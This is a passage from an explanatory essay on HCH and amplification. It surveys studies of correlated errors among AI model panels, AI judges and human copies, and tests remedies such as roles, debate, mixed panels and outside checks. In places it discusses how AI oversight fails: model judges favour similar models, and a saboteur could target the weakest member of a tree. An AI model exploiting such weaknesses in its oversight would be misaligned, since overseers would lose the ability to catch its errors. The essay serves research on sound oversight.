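Using models from different companies did little to prevent this. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while models from different families averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. For six of the nine models, dropping that model alone made the majority vote more accurate.

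Kohli also tried several ways to make the models differ. New wording, a different order of the three labels and a temperature of 0.5 all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, which left 1.94 effective votes, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that voting helps more when a model reasons first, because the two experiments measured different things. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared samples of one model, mostly on problems where reasoning can go wrong in many ways. Kohli's models each answered once and had three labels to choose from, so reasoning could spread the wrong answers over fewer options. If the models reason alike, reasoning may also have led them to misread a sentence in the same way.

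More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not reliably improve the panel's accuracy either. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%, while a standard statistical method that estimates each voter's reliability without an answer key gave 70.7%. Weights that accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on the likelier-explanation task. In most cases the best single model did better than any of these methods, but identifying that model requires an answer key.

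### How good the human comparison is

Kohli reports that ten human votes on the same questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task. This implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16, so nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

The comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If most people share a blind spot about a pair of sentences, their mistake becomes the correct answer, and any model that avoids it is marked wrong. The majority answer from a large enough sample of these people will therefore always match the key, except where their votes are nearly tied, and this lowers their error correlation. The gap between people and models is probably smaller on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on people's votes.

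For each question, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of a hundred, so the votes also didn't come from ten identifiable people. That gives a reasonable estimate for strangers from the same crowd, but it doesn't measure how alike two particular people are, and experts who trained together may be much more alike.

Some of the models' shared errors were differences of opinion rather than clear mistakes. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of the pairs that people disagreed about most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "right" label. But disagreement among people doesn't explain the low number of effective votes. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and even fewer on RewardBench, where human votes don't set the answer.

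The prediction of 94% under independence also needs careful interpretation. Kohli divided the questions into three levels of difficulty and found that this explained 6.8% of the shortfall. But the levels were based on how much people disagreed, and a sentence pair that is obvious to people can be hard for every model. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programmers, difficulty has to be measured for the population answering the questions. The result therefore shows that different questions are hard for models and for people, but not that the models' errors have some cause besides shared difficulty.

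Forecasting provides a second comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Events that nobody could have foreseen raise the correlation for any set of forecasters, so comparing people and models on the same questions would be more reliable.

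### Bigger and newer panels

Kohli's models mostly date from 2025 or earlier. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the first three tasks to 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Together, the 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. These figures imply an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than Kohli found on the same tasks. This may be partly because the panel included as many as five models from one company, but the newer models clearly still made many of the same mistakes.

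The figures for other panels are quite different. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models on RewardBench, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. The table also includes the three models that Zhang tested on stock recommendations and the panel of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič most often found best.

| Source | Panel | Error correlation ρ | Effective votes |
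|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 3 models | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 5 models | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| SynthAVE | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Agreement Overstates Evidence | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

How alike AI models are depends on the models and the questions, as it did for people. You also can't tell from the effective number of votes whether a panel beats its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič's five models reached 83.2% by voting, 22 points above their average member, but the strongest member alone scored 86.8%. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than every individual judge. On the Fermi problems, the average of five models from different developers was more accurate than the best of the five. Their biases pointed in different directions often enough to partly cancel.

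*SynthAVE* found a clearer family effect than Kohli did, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even nearly identical models can therefore differ more in their errors than repeated samples of one model usually do, though these figures come from different questions.

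Li and colleagues also calculated how many randomly chosen people would represent human opinion as accurately as the 32 models. On each question, they compared the share of models choosing each label with the share among a hundred people. The models were as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 people, depending on the task. They estimated that adding unlimited models of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, respectively.

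Choosing a panel's models carefully helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The gain may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same questions.

### What a measured correlation is good for

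Li and Hai used a slightly different measure, called latent correlation. They assume that each model gives a case a hidden score and approves the case if the score passes a cut-off. Latent correlation is the correlation between two models' scores. The median was 1.00 for samples from the same model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. If both models are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary ρ of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure.

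If all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √r)

where p is the accuracy of one model, r is the latent correlation and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. With p = 80% and r = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. If r were zero, it would never be wrong.

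A majority vote often isn't the best rule. If accepting a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a good one, a panel should require more approvals. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half the items, used them to choose how many approvals to require, and tested the choice on the other half. Most of the benefit came from considering which mistakes were worse. Choosing the number as if errors were independent cut the average harm from mistakes by about 13% compared with a majority vote. Taking correlations into account cut it by another 3 percentage points and changed the required number in 41% of cases.

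### Choosing the same wrong answer

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong without choosing the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models that were both wrong chose the same answer, using published results for hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests.

On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. One model from Google and one from Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

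Test writers try to make wrong answers tempting, so models can easily agree on them more often than they would by chance, as students would. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even when they had different developers. The people who practised estimating the number of stars on a screen changed in a similar way, since most of their remaining errors were ones they repeated.

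Part of the trend could come from bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, which will count as a shared error. Bad questions can remain even after expert review. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, one had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)", and two were about a document that the models hadn't been given.

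The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and the average score of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy, but so did giving the weakest model, which scored 58%, the same vote as the strongest.

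They also take the fact that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But each question has four options, so fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the group knows.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

A tree also needs copies to check each other's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models are too generous to answers from similar models. They measured similarity as

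(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Unlike ρ, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it also takes into account how much probability a model gives to each option.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

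Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. For HCH, this means a second model from the same family may be a poor check on the first.

Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on questions that were harder for the models, so difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models that had been further trained to follow instructions.

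Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. In iterated amplification, X learns from a person working with copies of X. The copies have no knowledge that X lacks, so anything new has to come from the person or from splitting the question into smaller ones.

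### Sameness in open-ended answers

Splitting a question is an open-ended task, and a tree of subquestions fails if nobody thinks of a necessary one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much models repeat themselves and each other on such tasks. They took 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a slogan, and had each of 25 models respond to each request 50 times. They compared the responses using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

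When a model answered the same request several times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lacked a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness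 remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also often use the river metaphor.

Newer models described time in somewhat more varied ways, but most responses still included the river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 recent models, and 80.5% included the river, compared with 90.2% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The newer responses also contained many less common images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

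That is a better result for splitting questions than for voting. The river would win every vote, but someone collecting subquestions can keep the rare ones too. If a model mentions the suitcase in 1 plan out of 50, asking it 50 times and merging the lists gives about a 64% chance of including it. Asking again won't help if the model never mentions it.

### What carries over to people

Repeated voting should have the same effect with human copies as with models, because the effect depends only on how often each answer comes up. A large panel settles on the answer its members give most often, whether they are copies of a model or copies of Hugh.

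The size of the correlation is harder to apply to copies of a person. A model's answers vary because it chooses words partly at random, to a degree its owner can set, while a person's vary with attention, mood and what comes to mind. Nobody knows how much these would differ between perfect copies of Hugh, and under Christiano's strictest definition they wouldn't differ at all. The models' figure of 0.78 falls within the range for repeated guesses at the casino, but that is weak evidence about Hugh's errors on other tasks.

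Panels of different models are a poor guide to communities of people, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and some train on the output of other models. A plumber and a roofer have less in common than two such models. On Kohli's figures, nine strangers count as roughly twice as many votes as nine models, though the true advantage may be smaller. Replacing copies of Hugh with different people could therefore help more than replacing copies of one model with other models. Experts who rely on the same few sources may be more like the models, as the baseball experts probably were.

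The model figures are the relevant ones for somebody building a tree out of models. The builder can measure them in advance by giving the model and its possible partners subquestions with known answers and seeing which partner avoids the model's mistakes. As with Hugh, though, the test works only on questions that somebody can check, and the correlations in these studies changed considerably from one task to another.

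## Ways to put diversity back and what tests of them show

If copies of Hugh fail together too often, a builder can try to make the copies differ or bring in someone or something else. The mildest remedies keep every copy the same person and vary only chance factors. The most drastic give the results of a laboratory balance or a proof checker precedence over his judgment. Remedies that rely less on one mind can usually address more kinds of blind spot, but most of them also cost more.

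### Chance, and clones sampled from an imitator's guesses

Random variation among copies corrects occasional mistakes but not the errors they all share. Rewording questions and raising the temperature did little to help panels of AI models, and Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found similar results with 23 open models. Giving a model's copies a range of temperatures instead of a single one changed the accuracy of their vote by less than half a percentage point.

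An imperfect imitation of Hugh can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an AI system has learned to predict Hugh's answers but is uncertain about his favourite colour. Each time the question comes up in a tree, the system samples an answer from its guesses, so one clone might say blue and another green. The tree then contains many slightly different people, any of whom could be Hugh given what the system has learned.

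Some of these clones may lack Hugh's blind spots. Suppose Hugh doesn't know that salt can raise a moisture meter's reading, but the system assigns a 30% chance that he does. If ten clones separately list what could raise the reading, there is a 97% chance that at least one will mention salt. But the clones differ only where the system is uncertain about Hugh. If it has observed him misreading meters for years, every clone will misread them too. The clones therefore share more of Hugh's blind spots as the system imitates him more accurately.

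Sampling also breaks connections between Hugh's answers. Suppose he always allows half an hour for his suitcase, either when he estimates the flight's delay or when he estimates the trip into town, and the system gives each possibility equal odds. Real copies of Hugh would always count the half hour once, but sampled clones would leave it out a quarter of the time and count it twice another quarter, even though each answer on its own is a reasonable guess at what Hugh would say.

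Checking the system's predictions one question at a time can't reveal this problem, and checking many of Hugh's answers together soon takes a lot of resources. Christiano was optimistic that trees of sampled clones would be useful, but pessimistic about predicting the real HCH while preserving these connections.

### Giving copies different roles

Someone building a system from copies of Hugh could tell one copy to think like an accountant and another like an engineer. This might help the copies think of things Hugh knows but would otherwise overlook. It can't supply knowledge he lacks, since a copy told to think like a plasterer still knows only what Hugh knows about plaster.

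Ferreira and colleagues tested whether giving copies different personas helps, using teams of three copies that discussed each question. They wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and used each model's internal representations to pick the three most different ones. These teams did worse than plain copies on school maths problems and common-sense questions. Teams with three nearly identical personas did worse still, losing between 4 and 7 points on three of the tests. So playing any role seems to have hurt these small models, while variety among the roles helped slightly. More varied personas were meant to make the copies' first answers disagree more often, but they did not.

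More ordinary roles have done better. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), between 2 and 16 copies of a small model voted on seven sets of questions. Giving the copies roles such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician" raised their best average score from 65.5% to 66.0%.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave copies of a model roles suited to the subject. With a doctor and a psychologist among the roles, a vote on medical questions was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.4% for copies without roles. On school maths problems, a team with a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7%, compared with 94.0% for copies without roles. A relevant role may help a model use knowledge it already has, but the gain on medical questions was small.

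### Letting the copies talk

Discussion could help if one copy notices something the others missed. A fair test would compare discussion with a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation, because a discussion among several copies takes much more computation than a single answer, and extra computation can also improve a vote.

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions and then discuss them for up to five rounds. With both models they reported, a vote on the five first answers was right more often than the best form of discussion. For one model, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. For the other model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

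A simple model of discussion shows how copies can exchange answers without getting closer to the truth on average. In the model, a copy's belief is like an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. The copy sees five answers, each of which is right with probability 0.6, and adds a ball for each. On average it adds 3 right balls and 2 wrong ones, leaving 9 and 6, which is still 60% right. An individual discussion can still move the copy's belief toward the right answer or away from it.

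Real discussions don't have to balance so neatly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a round of discussion corrects a wrong copy with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. Discussion then makes the copies more accurate on average only if their accuracy before the round is below

a ÷ (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Talking then makes copies who are right 60% of the time more accurate and copies who are right 90% of the time less accurate.

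Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or with a method on a similar budget, systems whose members communicated were 4.2 points less accurate on average, and they did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were designed to question such systems, so they aren't a fair sample of the research. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a study in which discussion beat voting by 1.3 points at equal computing time, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

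Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion and voting performed about equally well. Three copies talking for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote on nine separate answers averaged 84.8% with less than a third of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Discussion did correct more answers than it spoiled. However, long discussions sometimes exceeded the models' memory and left them unable to answer. Fixing this shrank discussion's deficit in one set of comparisons from 1.8 points to almost nothing, so the same problem may have made discussion look worse than it is in some earlier studies.

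Copies may do better revising their answers alone than discussing them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested both methods with copies of three models. On a set of hard exam questions, private revision scored 2.7 to 6 points higher than discussion and used between a third and a half as many tokens.

Discussion in a tree also makes shared errors harder to see. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small Llama model discussed 250 exam questions and were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A copy of Hugh should therefore trust a unanimous report less if the copies behind it discussed the question first.

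### Different evidence and different training

If every copy has seen the same evidence, discussion can help them think but can't add information about the answer. If they have seen different evidence, they can learn from each other. Suppose three copies each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. No copy alone knows anything about the answer, and neither do any two together, but all three can work it out.

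Copies have to pass on what they know, though, and in one test they mostly didn't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies a choice of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time, but the five copies were right 18.2% of the time after a discussion, which is worse than guessing. A vote of 30 copies that each saw part of the evidence was right 1% of the time.

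Every copy mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The model was small, and newer ones may share information better, but the problem is relevant to HCH, where nobody sees the whole question. Giving copies different evidence can correct a false belief only if the copy with the missing fact realises that it matters to another copy.

Copies could also study different things. One Hugh could spend a year with a plasterer, learn about salt and come back. This fills gaps in his knowledge that role-playing can't, but he may keep his old habits, such as ignoring how common leaks are.

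*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the nearest test with models, using a pair of judges that differed only in their training seed. An unlimited panel of such judges would be worth about 2.7 effective votes. That is roughly twice the limit for repeated samples of one model, though the two figures come from different questions and may not be comparable. A Hugh who has studied for years is no longer quite the person whose judgment HCH was supposed to extend.

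### Different people and different models

In a comment on Udell's precautions against adversarial questions, Joe Collman pointed out that the H in a working system almost certainly wouldn't be one person. It would more likely be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers, or whatever process produces the answers the AI learns from, so he suggested reading H as "human process". Udell agreed that a research group with rules and tools might be harder to mislead, but said he would need to think about it more. Collman still saw value in starting with a single person, so that nobody dismisses the problems too quickly.

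If H is a team of three, the tree consists of copies of that team, so the team's blind spots appear throughout the tree. Those blind spots depend on how the team makes decisions. If the members pool their lists of subquestions, they miss a question only when all three overlook it. If they vote, they are wrong when at least two of them are. If one member always makes the final decision, the team has that member's blind spots, whatever the others know.

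Ought wanted the workers who take turns standing in for one H to be interchangeable, so any diversity among them is accidental. That diversity also helps little if they only work on different parts of a question, because then nobody can notice another person's mistake.

Tests give limited support for putting several different AI models on the same question. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, using three models from different developers raised the best average score from 65.5% to 71.5%, and also giving them different roles raised it to 76.9%. But the 65.5% is an average across panels that each used copies of one of the three models, so these figures don't show that a mixed panel beats copies of the strongest one.

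Ferreira and colleagues also built 80 teams of three different models. A vote on nine answers, three from each model, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% when the models discussed the questions. On some sets of questions, weak and middling teams beat single answers from their best member by more than 10 points. Part of this gain came from repetition, since on the two knowledge tests, taking nine answers from one model rather than one raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points.

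Ability still mattered most. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% after discussion, teams of middling ones 87.0%, and teams of weak ones 75.6%. Reducing the correlation between members doesn't always improve the vote much. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model, the correlation fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

A builder might get a better panel by choosing members for low correlation. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested this idea in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, using 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false questions made from 4,183 medical exam questions. They used 80% of the true-or-false questions to see where each model went wrong, and tested panels on the rest. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the truth, given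 the answers of the models already chosen.

A panel of five chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the best model alone was wrong 16.9% of the time, so combining the five most accurate models gave no improvement. A rule that put more weight on avoiding similar members chose GPT-4.1-nano third, although that model was right only 66.8% of the time. The error of panels chosen by that rule levelled off at about 17.3%.

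Larger panels of models did worse under every rule. Turkmen and colleagues combined the models' answers by looking up how often each pattern of answers had meant "true". Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and most are too rare to learn from. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that choosing the most accurate models would be best if errors were independent. Selecting for difference can therefore help only when errors are correlated, and even then the gain in this test was under one point.

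Mixed models may be more useful for thinking of subquestions. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the number of distinct ideas that groups of models produced. When all the members were copies of one model, giving some of them authority over the rest made the ideas more alike, and mixing models restored the variety. Across 20 topics, mixed groups of equals produced more varied ideas than any group of copies. This variety could add the suitcase to Hugh's plan for the evening, though the score doesn't measure whether the ideas are any good.

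### People and models together

People and models often make different mistakes, so a panel with both might correct more of them. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with news headlines. Half were real, and half had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. Eighteen models judged how likely each headline was to be real, and Abels and Lenaerts compared these judgments with those people had made about the same headlines in an earlier study.

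People were right 55% of the time on average and models about 61%, but people's errors were much less alike. On a scale where 0 means two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means one judge was wrong every time the other was, pairs of people averaged 0.39, pairs of models 0.86 and pairs in mixed groups 0.55.

The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The simple average gives every member equal weight. The other method sets each member's weight on each topic using headlines with known answers, and is tested on different headlines.

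| Group | Simple average | Learned weights for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Adding people to a simple average of randomly chosen models slightly lowered accuracy, because the people were weaker judges. All of the simple averages also scored below GPT-4o alone (72.1%). Most of the benefit of mixing came from weighting each judge by how far to trust them on each topic. Nobody can learn those weights directly for questions with no known answers, as in HCH.

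Mixing people and models also can't by itself cancel a bias that both have. On genuine headlines, both found good news about White people more believable than good news about African Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.17 for the average of the people, 0.24 for the models and 0.21 for both together. In the best mixed group, learned weights cut the gap to 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant. The weights could reduce the bias because the answer key showed which judges were less biased.

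### Checks from outside

An experiment, a reference work or a proof checker can correct an error that every available person and model makes. If all the surveyors wrongly believe that a moisture meter measures only water, someone can weigh a piece of plaster, dry it and weigh it again. Any salt stays in the plaster, so the lost weight is water.

These checks also fit the original idea of HCH. Christiano's definition of considered judgment gave the person all their normal tools, and someone who looks things up is still using their own judgment. Of all the remedies, these checks bring in the most new information while leaving Hugh unchanged.

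These checks can fail because Hugh decides what to check and what the result means. Suppose he uses a proof checker on the bat-and-ball problem but misreads "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1". The checker will accept a valid proof that the ball costs 10 cents. If he is sure about his meter, he won't think to weigh plaster. Checks should therefore be routine, or applied to a random sample of answers, instead of depending on whether Hugh feels unsure.

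Ought thought that copies could safely look things up in Google or Wikipedia, since their information changes slowly. Actions that change the world are harder to coordinate. One copy might turn up the heating to dry a wall while another was measuring its dampness. Ought suggested a kind of access that only one copy can hold at a time, and that a copy gives up when it passes it on.

Outside checks can also make discussion worthwhile. If discussion corrects 30% of wrong copies and misleads 10% of right ones, a group that starts out 90% accurate gains 3 percentage points and loses 9. If an outside check must approve every change of mind, and it approves 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, the group gains 2.7 points and loses 1.8.

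Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect check by letting copies keep a right answer once they had found it. On logic questions, this raised the accuracy of a five-round discussion from 50% to 68%. The gain shows that the copies often found the right answer and then abandoned it, but nobody has such a check for questions with unknown answers.

### What mixing people costs

Mixing people brings back the problem of messages getting garbled as they pass from one person to another. If each handover garbles 1% of messages, a question passed down ten levels and its answer passed back up will be misunderstood at least once about 18% of the time. Saunders suggested that a manual could reduce this problem by giving definitions and examples of how to read each kind of question.

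People also want different things. When members of a tree compare two transit systems, one may care mostly about cost and another about access for disabled passengers. They can disagree without either making a mistake, and no experiment will settle the matter. If they work in different parts of the tree, the final answer may depend on who got which subquestion, and it won't represent anyone's considered judgment. A member might also slant an answer to favour the system they prefer.

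Weaker members are another drawback, as the panels of models showed. An outsider who is wrong more often than Hugh may still notice things he misses, but shouldn't necessarily have an equal vote.

Mixing people also increases the number of arguments that mislead at least one person. Suppose 1% of the arguments a tree encounters would mislead any given person. If everyone is a copy of Hugh, the same 1% mislead everyone. With five people whose weaknesses are independent, 4.9% of arguments mislead at least one of them, but only about 0.001% mislead a majority and almost none mislead all five.

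Whether this helps depends on how the tree uses those people. If they vote on the same question, the group is much harder to mislead. If each works alone on a part that has to be right, a saboteur can look for the one person who will fall for a given argument, so diversity is a disadvantage unless somebody else checks that person's work.

### Where one outsider helps most

Suppose there is room for only one different person, so two copies of Hugh and an outsider answer 10,000 questions. The copies share a blind spot on 2% of them, and the outsider has an independent blind spot on 2%. For simplicity, assume that nobody makes slips and that people who are wrong about the same question give the same wrong answer.

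The copies are both wrong on 200 questions, and the outsider is right on 196 of those. In a majority vote, the copies always outvote the outsider, so the panel is wrong 2% of the time, as Hugh would be alone. But if any disagreement triggers further inquiry, the only wrong answers that go unquestioned are the 4 on which all three are wrong, or 0.04%.

| Panel | Rule | Wrong answers that pass | Questions needing inquiry |
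|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | Majority | 2% | None |
| Three copies | Inquiry if anyone disagrees | 2% | None |
| Two copies and an outsider | Majority | 2% | None |
| Two copies and an outsider | Inquiry if anyone disagrees | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Three independent people | Majority | 0.12% | None |

This works only if the inquiry is accurate. The panel disagrees on 392 questions, and the copies are wrong on half of them. If another copy of Hugh settles each disagreement, he will side with the other Hughs, and the error rate will go back to 2%. If the inquiry uses an experiment or another outside check and gets 90% of the cases right, the error rate will be about 0.43%.

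The outsider's blind spots also have to differ from Hugh's. If the error correlation between Hugh and the outsider were 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine AI models on the main task, all three would be wrong together on about 0.8% of questions. That is twenty times the figure for an independent outsider, but less than half of Hugh's own error rate. The second copy of Hugh adds nothing in this example, because the outsider would disagree with one Hugh on exactly the same questions as with two. In practice, a second copy would catch some slips.

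In a tree, the outsider's position matters as much as the rule. Suppose the top copy omits a necessary subquestion 10% of the time, and each of ten sub-answers on unrelated subjects is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose also that the outsider has the same weaknesses but errs independently, and that an inquiry settles every disagreement correctly.

| What the outsider does | Trees with a wrong answer |
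|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.5% |
| Answers one of the ten subquestions as well | 25.0% |
| Adds to the top copy's list of subquestions | 19.1% |
| Answers all ten subquestions as well | 10.4% |
| Adds to the list and answers all ten | 1.4% |

An outsider who can do only one job helps most by adding to the list of subquestions at the top. If a subquestion is missing there, nobody lower down can repair the omission, and the outsider can prevent it without outvoting anyone. Answering all ten subquestions prevents more errors in total but takes ten times as many answers, and no outsider could come close to answering every subquestion in a tree with a billion copies.

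After the top list, the outsider's time is probably best spent on the sub-answers the final answer depends on most, and they should be able to demand an outside check when they disagree with Hugh. For the damp wall, the outsider could ask what else raises a moisture meter's reading, then have someone weigh the plaster even if every copy of Hugh is sure the wall is wet.
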